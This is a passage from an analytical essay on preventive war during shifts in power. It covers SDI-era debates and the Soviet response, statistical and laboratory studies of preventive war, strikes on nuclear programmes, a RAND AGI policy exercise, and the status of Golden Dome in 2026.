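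Gray thought it almost certain that both sides would want to keep large offensive forces during the transition, although he said that a treaty cutting them deeply would help SDI considerably. He argued that Soviet planners should at no point in the transition have a plausible theory of victory, and that the United States should not rely on defences until they had been shown to work. This approach would protect the United States from being caught partway through with too few missiles and defences that didn't work. It would do much less for the Soviet Union, which would face an opponent that could still strike first and was adding defences against retaliation.

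Gray knew that this would worry Moscow, and he thought the worry was useful. He argued that Soviet leaders would agree to deep cuts only if they expected the balance to keep shifting against them. He called their anxieties "the engine of arms control progress" and added that the United States could always reduce its own offensive forces to calm them. This is a considerable gamble, because the expectation of steady decline is also the main motive for preventive war. A government that expects to decline will negotiate only if it believes a deal would hold.

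He also expected a defended America to appear more willing to use nuclear weapons first, on a limited scale, to defend its allies, though he thought presidents would trust the shield too little to be reckless. Some allies might have found that willingness comforting. According to the officials in the National Security Archive interviews, Soviet leaders wanted nuclear forces partly so that the United States would never feel safe enough to impose its will in Europe.

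Payne later made a more modest proposal in *Deterrence Via Mutual Vulnerability?* (2022). He argues that vulnerability comes in degrees, and that a defence against small nuclear strikes could weaken threats of limited attack while retaliation continued to deter large attacks. This would avoid most of the dangers of a full transition if the rival had a large, well-protected force, but not if few of its warheads would survive a first strike.

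### Would the far side be safe?

Most critics of SDI said it would not work, but Charles Glaser, in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), asked what would happen if it did. He argued that two countries with excellent defences might be less secure than two that could destroy each other, because the balance between them would be fragile.

Gray told Congress that another twenty or thirty Soviet warheads would make no difference in 1983, when each side had thousands, but that the same number hidden in a disarmed world could give Moscow the means to dominate everyone. He concluded that disarmament would require defences. However, the same problem would arise in a world where defences stopped everything. A country that discovered how to get thirty warheads through would suddenly have an enormous advantage, so each side would look for such a discovery and fear that the other had already made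 it. Completing the defences would not close windows of vulnerability permanently, because any advance in missiles or decoys could open them again.

Glaser also expected large conventional wars to become more likely once governments worried less about nuclear escalation.

Glaser's argument has to be weighed against the lives that defences would save. If defences cut the deaths in a nuclear war by 90 percent, the chance of war could rise almost tenfold without increasing the expected number of deaths. His argument is therefore strongest if defences are unlikely to perform that well in an actual war, or if countries that had them would fight much more often. Neither seems far-fetched, since nobody could test defences against a full attack, and the great powers fought each other regularly before 1945.

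### Nitze's conditions

In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, Nitze, by then an arms control adviser to the Reagan administration, set out three conditions for a defence. It had to be effective, it had to be able to survive a direct attack, and adding to it had to cost less than overcoming it, a condition usually called cost-effectiveness at the margin.

Nitze also described three phases. For at least ten years the superpowers would keep relying on retaliation, while reducing their offensive weapons and researching defences. In the transition they would deploy defences gradually, preferably by agreement, as offensive forces continued to shrink. Finally, if everything went well, they might eliminate nuclear weapons. He admitted that the wrong mixture of offence and defence during the transition could tempt one side to strike first in a crisis.

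Suppose that the Soviet Union can add a warhead for $5 million and the United States must spend $10 million to stop it. The Soviet Union can then stay ahead of the defence at half the cost, and American spending on the defence leads to an arms race. If the costs are reversed, building more warheads is hopeless, and Nitze expected the Soviet Union to shift its spending towards its own defences.

Nitze's test is a sensible way to judge whether a shield is worth buying, but a poor way to judge whether the transition will be peaceful. Building more weapons is normally the declining side's best alternative to war, and the rival cannot outbuild a shield that passes the test. Before its deterrent failed, the rival would need either its own shield or a treaty that left it enough warheads to get through. Nitze recognised this in his plan for a cooperative transition, but the plan could not make the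 Soviet Union cooperate, and a rich builder would have less reason to cooperate once it was winning.

### Attacking the shield before it is finished

The requirement that a defence survive an attack arose largely from the plan to put much of SDI in orbit. Satellites follow predictable paths, and launching a large number of them takes years. A rival could attack them without killing anyone, and so might hope to destroy the defence without starting a nuclear war.

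Suppose that the builder launches 20 battle stations a year until it has 100, and that the rival has 100 anti-satellite interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of destroying a station:

| Years of construction | Stations in orbit | Stations likely to survive an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 30 |

The rival loses part of this option with each year it waits. Attacking the finished system would also open a gap for the rival's missiles. The builder would know that, and might take any attack on its satellites as the start of a missile strike.

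The danger would be greatest in a crisis. Hermann's *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations* explains how a balance that is stable in peacetime can break down in a crisis. Leaders discover weaknesses in their own forces and read the other side's precautions as preparations for attack, until striking first looks better than waiting. A half-built missile defense would create many opportunities for both problems. The builder might learn that a third of its satellites were out of order, or the rival might see the whole system go on alert and not know whether the builder meant to defend itself or to attack.

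Engineers and strategists proposed several remedies:

- Armour, manoeuvring and decoys would make each satellite harder to destroy. They would also make it heavier, and so more expensive to launch.
- Satellites could shoot back. Weapons that can destroy an approaching interceptor can usually destroy the rival's satellites as well, so this would probably frighten the rival further.
- The superpowers could agree on zones around each other's satellites that nobody else might enter. This would help against space mines, which are explosive satellites that trail a target at close range, but much less against a fast interceptor fired from the ground.
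- The builder could use many small interceptors instead of a few large stations. In the late 1980s SDI adopted a plan of this kind, called Brilliant Pebbles. If 1,000 small interceptors replaced the 100 stations in the example, the same attack would leave about 930.
- The builder could start on the ground, with defences around its missile silos. These protect retaliation rather than cities and give the rival less reason for alarm.

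Deploying many interceptors looks like the best technical defense against an attack on the finished system. This helps less in the first months, when few interceptors are in orbit, unless the builder can launch them very quickly. A rapid launch, however, would make the shift in power more abrupt. Starting with ground-based defenses avoids this problem but gives up the protection of cities that Reagan had promised.

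### The offer to share

Reagan's own remedy was to share the technology with the Soviet Union. He raised the possibility during the 1984 election campaign and repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. In a letter of July 1986, he proposed that either side wishing to deploy a defence after 1991 should first offer a plan for sharing its benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of negotiation failed, that side could deploy anyway.

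Reagan seems to have meant his offer to share missile defenses with the Soviet Union. If both sides had received equally good defenses at the same time, neither would have gone through a period of decline in which it might consider war. But Gorbachev did not believe the offer. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he replied that the United States would not even share oil equipment or milking machines.

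He had good reason for doubt. The United States restricted exports of much less sensitive technology to communist countries. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before there was anything to share, and could not bind his successors. The last part of Reagan's proposal also let the United States deploy alone if the talks broke down, so the side that was ahead could deploy its defenses by bargaining so hard that the talks failed.

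The American military had its own reason to resist sharing the technology, because anyone who receives a working defence can study how to defeat it. Sharing everything would have shown Moscow how to penetrate the American defence, while withholding the most important parts would have given Moscow a defence that the United States knew how to beat.

Sharing the technology might have been more believable if it had happened piece by piece before deployment, with engineers from both countries working on the same system. But that would have required so much trust that the shield would probably have been unnecessary.

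### How Moscow responded

Soviet leaders immediately and publicly accused Reagan of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. American analysts applied the same logic to the Soviet Union. In an intelligence estimate on Soviet forces for 1983, they judged that Moscow would have little confidence in its defences against a full American attack but would value them against a weakened American retaliation.

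The Soviet response was much less urgent in private. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs it from the Kataev papers. The commission that ran the defence industry scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none concerned the American programme. In August Moscow proposed a treaty banning space weapons and stopped testing its anti-satellite system. Podvig attributes both steps mainly to earlier efforts, but they would have been strange moves for a government that expected to have to shoot down a shield soon. A scientific panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov advised that prototypes of lasers and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

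The Soviet defence industry was more enthusiastic and used SDI to argue for funding. In July 1985 the government approved two large packages of research on missile defences and space weapons. Many of the projects had begun in the 1970s. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed its own missile defence, but the government did not commit to deploying one.

The most visible result was Skif-DM, a test spacecraft for an orbiting laser weapon. The industry rushed to finish it. But by early 1987 Soviet leaders were trying to restrict weapons in space, and officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The spacecraft flew that May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Podvig thinks the failure probably saved Moscow from diplomatic embarrassment.

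By then the government was turning to cheaper ways of defeating an American shield. In July 1987 its Defence Council received two programmes of countermeasures:

- New engines would shorten the time in which a missile's exhaust made it easy to find, while spinning missiles and heat-absorbing coatings would blunt lasers.
- Some missiles would split into as many as ten separate upper stages early in flight, giving the defence many targets instead of one.
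- Decoys, manoeuvring warheads and gliding warheads would confuse or evade whatever was left of the defence.
- Anti-satellite weapons would attack the orbiting parts of the shield. One of these, Naryad-V, used interceptors that could sit on ordinary missiles in silos, and planners at one point discussed as many as a hundred.

Most of this relied on proven technology and was fairly inexpensive. It gave Soviet leaders enough confidence to negotiate, and later in 1987 they effectively stopped insisting on limits to SDI. If their engineers were right, SDI would have failed Nitze's cost test, and Moscow never faced a defense it could not outbuild.

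Podvig mentions no proposal for a preventive attack, either on the United States or on its first defensive satellites. This is some evidence that there was none, because Kataev's papers cover the Soviet answer to SDI in detail. But they are mainly about weapons programmes, and a discussion of when to start a war would more likely be in the files of the General Staff or the Politburo. The purpose of the anti-satellite weapons is also unclear. The same interceptor could clear a path for missiles during a war or destroy a partly built defence in peacetime, and Podvig does not establish which use the planners had in mind.

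The Soviet leadership did fear attack in these years. Its intelligence services had been looking for signs of an American surprise strike since 1981, two years before SDI was announced. Hermann points out that the American Pershing II missiles, which began arriving in West Germany in late 1983, could destroy much of the Soviet command system with little or no warning. This gave Soviet leaders a reason to consider preemption in a crisis. That reason was unrelated to SDI's shield, which was at least ten years away, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed it by banning the Pershing IIs.

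### Reykjavik and the negotiated route

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons on condition that both sides stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years and confine work on space defences to the laboratory. The Potomac Institute's essay on the summit, *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, which draws on the research of SDI's first chief scientist, takes its title from this condition. Reagan was willing to promise not to deploy defences for ten years but would not accept the limit on testing, and Gorbachev withdrew his concessions.

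Reagan's counterproposal would have changed the order of the transition by having both sides destroy all their ballistic missiles over ten years before they were free to deploy defences. Because no missiles would be left by then, the defences could not take away either side's missile deterrent. Gorbachev asked why anyone would still need them, and Reagan answered that they would be insurance against cheating, much as Gray had told Congress.

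Deploying the shield last was better than deploying it first, but this order favored the United States. The Soviet Union depended mainly on land-based missiles, while the United States was much stronger in bombers and cruise missiles, which the proposal did not restrict at that stage. Moscow would have given up its strongest weapons in return for a promise about what the United States would do ten years later. Gorbachev's condition would have shifted the larger risk to the United States by preventing it from learning whether the shield worked.

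Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the military to work out which forces it would need if the two sides agreed on reductions, and to speed up the countermeasures. Podvig concludes that SDI obstructed disarmament and that the countermeasures helped to remove the obstacle. Admirers of the programme argue that it forced Moscow to make concessions it would not otherwise have considered. The timing supports Podvig's view. Soviet negotiators returned to the talks without significantly changing their positions, and Moscow made its main concession on SDI, dropping the demand for limits, only because it no longer thought it needed them.

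The superpowers signed the START treaty in 1991, with strategic stability as a stated aim. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that they never agreed on what strategic stability meant, and that each used its own definition to press for the cuts it wanted. A negotiated defensive transition may therefore not require the two sides to share a theory of deterrence. It would still have to solve a harder problem than START did, because START reduced two large arsenals without requiring either government to trust missile defenses.

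SDI never got beyond the first stage of a transition, when the rival has time and cheap alternatives. Bargaining models and common sense both predict restraint under those conditions, so Soviet restraint cannot show which would have been right at a later stage. The records do show that the Soviet Union began preparing to attack a shield in orbit while its diplomats were trying to prevent one. It tested a Naryad-V interceptor in flight in November 1990, thirteen months before it dissolved. By Velikhov's estimate, the first prototypes of American laser weapons were still about ten years away.

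## Statistics, experiments and exercises: how often people act on a closing window

The American debate around 1950, the Soviet threats of 1969 and the Soviet response to SDI all ended without a preventive war, but three cases can't show how often such restraint fails. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns across many wars and many attacks on nuclear programmes. They have also put students, voters and policy experts in situations where their position would worsen with time.

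### Germany and Japan

In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states jump through them. Germany is a good test because its generals saw so many windows. Bismarck refused to attack France in 1875, and twelve years later he faced the same argument about Russia. In November 1887, as Silverstone recounts, Moltke and his deputy, Alfred von Waldersee, called for an attack that winter. Many officials believed that Germany's advantage would peak in 1888, when the army finished equipping itself with repeating rifles, new artillery and high-explosive shells. Bismarck agreed that the danger was growing but still refused. He said that if Austria attacked Russia on its own, Germany would not come to its aid.

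In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and faced a revolution at home. Germany would have had a far better chance against Russia then than in 1914, but did not attack. According to Levy, German generals in 1914 still expected to be able to beat Russia alone for years to come. But they feared that by 1917 they could no longer win a war against Russia and France together.

Germany had therefore let at least three windows close before it went to war, so a closing window was not enough by itself to cause war. In 1914 the murder of the Austrian archduke gave German leaders an occasion for war, and they promised Austria the support that Bismarck had refused. Germany also had a different emperor, William II, who as a prince in 1888 had complained that Bismarck didn't want another war and that William would have to "pay the interest on this delay later on".

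Japan in 1941 is a better guide to how a shield builder's rival might behave, because it attacked a country it knew to be stronger. Weak states rarely start preventive wars against strong ones. Levy calls Japan an important exception and cites the political scientist Dale Copeland, who describes a government that expected economic and military decline and chose war as the lesser evil. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, so each month of waiting used up fuel Japan could not replace. But Japan could get more oil by going to war and seizing fields in South-East Asia, whereas a rival that fired its missiles at a shield builder with submarines at sea would gain nothing comparable.

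Israel's leaders were in a somewhat similar position after Egypt arranged to buy Czech arms in 1955. They thought another war was inevitable, and Levy adds that they had failed to get arms from France or the United States. Israel attacked Egypt the following year.

Britain, by contrast, did not use force when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936. British leaders expected the shift in Germany's favour to be temporary, and they doubted that a war would solve their problem. These cases suggest that governments are more willing to attack when they see no other way to keep up, which agrees with the bargaining models. Letting a window close can still turn out badly, as it did for Britain, which fought a stronger Germany three years later.

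### How many wars were preventive?

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined all 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, because famous cases are a poor guide to frequency. He counted a war as preemptive or preventive when a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it, using a database that classifies states this way. His best estimate is that 29 percent of the wars, or about 23, fit this definition, though other ways of coding the data give between 19 and 33 percent. The share was 15 to 18 percent in the nineteenth century and 30 to 39 percent after 1945.

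Lindley's rule is simple enough to apply to every war, but applying it means inferring a government's motive from the kind of state it leads. A state can want to change the existing order and also fear decline, as Japan did in 1941. The rule would miss a preventive war by such a state. It would also count a war as preventive if a contented state started it for an unrelated reason.

The database has no information on how soon the attacker expected to be attacked, so Lindley can't separate preemption from prevention. The political scientist Dan Reiter studied the cases themselves and, in a 1995 article, found only three preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. If both counts are roughly right, most of Lindley's 23 wars were preventive.

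Lindley also finds that the attackers in these wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, while attackers who wanted to change the existing order had at least twice as much. He takes this as a sign of desperation. The finding seems to contradict Levy's view that weak states rarely start preventive wars, but this may be because of how Lindley measures power. He combines total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. In 1967, Israel's air force destroyed most of Egypt's in a morning, even though Israel had a small population and little steel.

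A more serious difficulty is that Lindley's 29 percent is a share of wars rather than of windows, so it would be the same whether states had faced 30 windows or 3,000. The political scientist Graham Allison starts from rivalries instead. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) cites his count of 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. But a rivalry has to be fairly tense before historians describe it as a challenge, so the count leaves out calmer rivalries. It also includes every war that followed, whoever started it and for whatever reason.

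*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) avoids much of this problem by estimating the chance of war between pairs of states. Preventive war depends on what leaders expect, but most data sets record only the power that states already have. Bell and Johnson therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, then tested whether those forecasts predicted attacks. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it.

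This is the best statistical support for the "better now than later" argument, because it tests expectations and covers pairs of states that stayed at peace. But war is rare for any pair in any year, so the absolute danger remains small even if the risk doubles, for example from one in a thousand to one in five hundred. A forecast may also differ from what leaders believed at the time.

Sudden changes are especially hard to forecast. Levy points out that the usual indicators track the gradual growth of armies and economies but miss jumps in military strength, including several of the ones most often blamed for preventive wars. They would not have shown the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway or Iraq's nuclear programme. A missile shield could stop a rival's last hundred surviving warheads while barely changing any of the six quantities in Lindley's index.

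### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A nuclear programme creates a clearer window than most shifts in power, because a country either has the bomb or doesn't. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. He regards such attacks as relatively rare, but finds that governments have seriously considered them a number of other times.

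Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which governments attacked nuclear programs or seriously considered doing so. They began in 2007, after Israel bombed a nuclear plant in Syria, according to their account at Good Authority, a political science site. The cases include wartime raids, such as those on German facilities in the Second World War, and surprise attacks in peacetime. Most counts of wars leave out the attacks that governments seriously considered and then dropped.

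States were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider doing so, if they had recently fought its owner, if the owner was highly autocratic, or if the two governments had very different foreign policies. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would threaten them enough.

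The estimate for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and another team later reproduced it from the same data and code. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly clear, but its size is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. Wartime raids may account for part of the result. Iran and Iraq, for instance, were already at war when they bombed each other's facilities, so they had little extra retaliation to fear.

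The finding about retaliation matters most for a defensive transition, but it is also the hardest to apply, because most of the targets had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A government may be sensible to risk conventional bombs and missiles to stop a nuclear programme. It doesn't follow that it would accept retaliation with a few dozen nuclear warheads to stop a missile shield.

Leaders also differ in how they respond to nuclear programmes. In a 2021 book, the political scientist Rachel Whitlark argues that their responses depend on beliefs they held before taking office, particularly about whether they could deter a hostile country once it had the bomb. Kennedy was more interested than Johnson in attacking China's programme, although China came closer to a bomb under Johnson. This is a fair argument against treating a state as a single calculating actor, but with so few leaders it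 is hard to separate the effects of their beliefs from those of their circumstances.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran fits the pattern in the older data, with an autocratic government, a long, violent quarrel with both attackers, and no nuclear weapons. It responded by firing more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, and Israeli and American defences stopped most of them.

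Missile defence therefore helped make a preventive attack bearable for Israel, and a partial shield might do the same for a builder that struck first. But dozens of missiles still got through and killed about thirty people. If they had carried nuclear warheads, they could have destroyed Israel. A defence that is good enough for attacking a country with conventional missiles may therefore be far too weak against one with nuclear missiles.

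It was hard to tell how much time the June attacks had gained. Early American estimates ranged from a few months to about two years, and international inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. An analysis published by Harvard's Belfer Center warns that attacks can push a nuclear programme underground and give the rest of the world a false sense of security. A rival that shot down interceptors in orbit could count what it had destroyed, but it would still have to guess how soon the builder could replace them.

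### Students in the laboratory

Historical data can't show what would have happened if power had shifted more slowly or war had cost more, but in a laboratory, researchers can change these conditions one at a time. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* turns Fearon's model into a game played for money. One player offers the other a share of a resource, and the other either accepts or fights for all of it. Fighting costs each player a fifth of one period's resource. The second player's chance of winning a fight falls from 70 percent in the first period to 30 percent in later periods.

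After each period, a computer decides at random whether the game continues. Tingley set the chance of continuing at 30 percent for 36 students and at 70 percent for another 36. This chance represents δ, the weight that the bargaining models give to the next period. The declining player should accept a good enough first offer at 30 percent, but should always fight at 70 percent because no first offer is good enough.

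Tingley expected a longer future to discourage cooperation, whereas researchers usually expect it to encourage cooperation because people who will meet again have a reason to behave well. The results gave his prediction some support. Once the students had some practice, they rejected 51 percent of first offers when the future was likely to be short and 63 percent when it was likely to be long. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = .08, testing only for an effect in the predicted direction). Among offers of at least half the resource, the rates were 45 and 61 percent, which is better evidence.

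The theory predicted that one group would never fight and the other always would, but the students' behavior was much less uniform. This was partly because the rising players offered too little. In the short game they should have offered 73 percent of the resource, but their offers averaged 63 percent even after practice, so the declining players had good reason to reject many of them.

Abbink and colleagues had 470 students in Nanjing play a simpler game with more variations. The two players divide ten tokens in each of two stages. If the declining player fights, the winner takes all 20 tokens and each side pays the cost of war. In the basic version, that cost is 5 tokens, and the declining player's chance of winning falls from 80 percent in the first stage to 30 percent in the second. Fighting in the first stage is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player can offer only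 10 in that stage, and nothing binds it to offer any more in the second.

| Version of the game | Expected value of fighting at once | Theory predicts | Declining players who fought at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 11 | War | 57% |
| Slightly smaller shift in power | 9 | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player's promises are binding | 11 | Peace | 44% |
| Players can exchange messages first | 11 | War | 29% |
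| Same opponent in all 20 rounds | 11 | War | 37% |
| War costs 9 tokens | 7 | Peace | 27% |
| War costs 1 token | 15 | War | 72% |

The commitment problem showed up clearly. When the declining player in the basic version let the first stage pass, the rising player offered an average of about half a token in the second. Rising players could announce a more generous plan beforehand, but the declining players rightly ignored these announcements.

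Binding promises helped less than the theory predicts because many rising players promised too little. They needed to promise at least 11 tokens over the two stages, but in 42 percent of cases they promised less. Even a credible commitment may not prevent a war if the rising side offers too little.

Letting pairs exchange messages for two minutes reduced fighting by about half, although in theory this should have had no effect. Many pairs used the time to agree on an equal split of the 20 tokens. The result is encouraging for diplomacy, but an equal split is an obvious solution when the stake is tokens. Two governments arguing about a missile shield would find it much harder to agree on what counts as equal.

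The cost of war made the largest difference. When war cost 9 tokens, only 8 percent of declining players fought after an offer of all ten tokens, and in the later rounds almost nobody fought. Even at that cost, fighting was still worth 7 tokens on average. A large nuclear war would do far more harm, so the experiment suggests that deliberate preventive war would be rarer still.

However, the students took time to reach this peace. Fights broke out in 27 percent of the costly games overall, mostly because declining players refused offers that they should have accepted in theory. Abbink and colleagues think some of them took a loss to teach the other side a lesson, and the rising players did learn to offer everything. Nuclear powers have no practice rounds in which to learn this, so a builder that made the smallest concession it thought its rival could tolerate might find that the rival would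 rather fight.

Abbink and colleagues point out that losing a few yuan is not like losing hundreds of millions of lives. The rising player in the game also cannot fight back or strike first. This rules out preemption, so the experiment isolates preventive war but represents a crisis less completely.

### Voters and officials

In survey experiments published in 2013, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked members of the public in Britain and the United States to imagine a country that was developing nuclear weapons. They randomly varied its description, including whether it was a democracy. About a third of British respondents supported a strike on its facilities if it was not a democracy, compared with about a fifth if it was. The gap was similar among Americans. Respondents found a democracy less threatening and were more reluctant on moral grounds to attack it.

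Because the description was varied at random, we can be fairly certain that it caused the difference. The answers are weaker evidence of what people would support in an actual crisis, because the respondents risked nothing and the imaginary country had no nuclear weapons yet. Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that Americans would support really bold action only out of great anger or great fright, and that the fright had to be "something more than a sudden new rise" in an opponent's strength. If he was right, the completion of a missile shield would not be enough to win public support for a preventive war, though a crisis might be.

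Role-playing exercises more closely resemble how governments decide. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of an exercise at the RAND Corporation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Participants, who had to advise the US president, first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached it already and asked the government for support. Participants thus had to consider a rival's coming advantage and then a possible advantage of their own.

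Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to reach it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also influenced how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but might make relations with China less stable in a crisis. Those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

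This is what the window argument predicts, but the participants' existing beliefs could also explain it. Someone who already favours a hard line on China may find it easier to believe in a first-mover advantage. RAND could test the window argument by telling half the groups that the advantage would last and the other half that it would soon disappear. The summary also reports tendencies without counts. The measures it describes include investment, looser energy rules and access to data, which are far milder than an attack.

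The participants had to judge whether China's timetable and the company's claim were technically believable, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether an advantage would last. Leaders facing a nearly finished missile shield would need the same ability.

### The windows nobody recorded

Historians know about nearly every war but only some of the occasions when a government considered one and decided against it. Suppose states faced 200 windows and went to war over 10. If historians knew of all 10 wars but only 20 of the windows that closed peacefully, war would seem to follow one time in three, when the true rate was one in twenty. Fuhrmann and Kreps reduce this bias by including attacks that governments considered and dropped, but they can include only those that left some trace.

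The record is also biased in the other direction. A rising state that fears attack may slow its build-up, hide it or make concessions, as France did when Choiseul kept its navy smaller than Britain's. The most dangerous windows may therefore never open, and those that do are partly the ones that rising states judged safe. If a government concluded from the record that nobody attacks over a closing window, and so built a shield at full speed, it would be ignoring the caution that helped produce that record.

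Attackers choose their targets too. No state has ever attacked another's nuclear arsenal to disarm it, so nobody has data on how attackers behave as such a target gradually loses its ability to retaliate. Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason for the absence of attacks. Fuhrmann and Kreps study targets that mostly couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, while the Cold War superpowers could for most of the period. A defensive transition would move a rival from the second group towards the first.

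The findings from the different methods are mostly consistent on what raises the risk. An expected loss of power made attacks more likely in Bell and Johnson's data and fighting more common in the laboratory. Hostility made attacks on nuclear programmes more likely, and survey respondents were more willing to strike a country they found threatening. The findings differ enormously on how often people act on these fears, with students fighting in about half of the basic games and governments rarely attacking at all. This is probably largely because governments risk far more by fighting than the students did, who took home only a little less money if they lost.

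For two large nuclear powers, the only direct evidence is that neither has ever started a preventive war against the other, and this is weaker than it sounds. Suppose such states have faced five serious windows since 1949, each with the same independent chance of war. Even if that chance were 45 percent, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no war. With ten windows, a 26 percent chance of war in each would give the same result, and with twenty, a 14 percent chance would. The real risk was probably much lower, because war would have been so destructive and the archives show leaders holding back for strong reasons. But that conclusion rests more on those reasons than on the number of peaceful years, and a working shield could weaken them.

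## Current assessments: orbital missile defence and advanced AI

Golden Dome has revived a question that SDI left open about how a rival would behave while a superpower was putting missile defences into orbit. Some analysts ask a similar question about artificial intelligence (AI), because they think a sufficiently capable system might help a state disarm a nuclear rival. The evidence on Golden Dome includes budgets, tests and official reactions, while nearly all writing on preventive war over AI consists of argument and judgement about systems that nobody has built.

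### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

No country has put a missile interceptor network in orbit. The American programme is still developing prototypes. Stein and colleagues describe them as satellites that would ram missiles whose engines are still burning.

General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force, who runs Golden Dome, gave the first public outline of his plans on 17 September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he described two stages. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect its existing systems to guard against an attack by a smaller hostile state and "decapitation", a surprise strike on the country's leaders. By 2035 it would add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons. The first stage is much narrower than President Trump's order of January 2025, which called for protection against every kind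 of missile attack, including by Russia and China.

In April 2026 the Space Force announced contracts worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies for prototype interceptors. The companies are competing for prizes at four milestones. In August Guetlein said that all 12 had passed the first, a set of ground tests of components such as propulsion and data links. Flight tests begin in 2027, when each company must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Success is worth $126 million, plus $40 million for the first company to succeed.

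On 1 December the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had cut SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the part of the contest covering satellite control software, and Firefly Aerospace and Booz Allen Hamilton from the part covering the launch of an interceptor from a spacecraft. Bloomberg's unnamed sources blamed poor results at the first milestone, which is hard to reconcile with Guetlein's announcement in August. UA.News' *SpaceX exits Golden Dome software competition in the US* adds that SpaceX is still competing on hardware.

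Golden Dome's cost and funding are at least as uncertain as the technology. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system meeting Trump's order in full would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. The two figures are hard to compare because the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its design. Congress provided $5.6 billion for the interceptors in July 2025, but by September 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, thought Golden Dome was unlikely to get a further $18 billion. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) says that in late November the administration asked for another $5 billion.

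The news site The Insider, drawing on the same Bloomberg report, cites a CBO estimate that the interceptor network alone could cost more than $700 billion. Guetlein has said that the Pentagon will not go ahead if the cost is too high. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have questioned its cost and whether it is needed.

These doubts give a rival good reason to wait, since the next Congress may do more to stop the interceptors than any attack could. An attack, or even a serious threat of one, might persuade hesitant members to fund the interceptors.

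The technical outlook also favours waiting. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* sees no prospect, for the foreseeable future, of a defence that could stop a major Russian or Chinese attack. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defences over about seventy years without demonstrating that it could intercept even one missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Some experts therefore want a defence against smaller attacks, and the article estimates how large these might be:

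| Attack | Missiles | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch | 1 | 5–10 |
| Limited strike by Russia or China to coerce the United States | 12 | 60 |
| Unauthorised launch by a Russian submarine | 16 | About 100 |
| Full attack by North Korea in the near future | 20 | Several on each missile |

The article also lists ragged retaliation, by forces that survive a first strike, among these smaller attacks. This complicates the Pentagon's more modest aim of stopping a limited strike. A defence that could stop 60 warheads would also remove more than half the deterrent of a rival left with a hundred, even if the builder meant it as protection against blackmail.

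Even this would be difficult. According to the article, the existing ground-based system is unlikely to cope reliably with more than a few missiles carrying simple countermeasures in the next 15 years, even with the planned improvements. Defending leaders against a surprise strike can also be stabilising, because it makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the people who would order it.

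### What Moscow and Beijing have said and done

The latest round of protests began after Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said on 14 September 2026 that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" able to defend its forces. He did not say what the weapons were, and they may have nothing to do with missile defence. Military Times' *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (2026) calls his statement the strongest acknowledgement yet by a Pentagon official that such weapons are in orbit.

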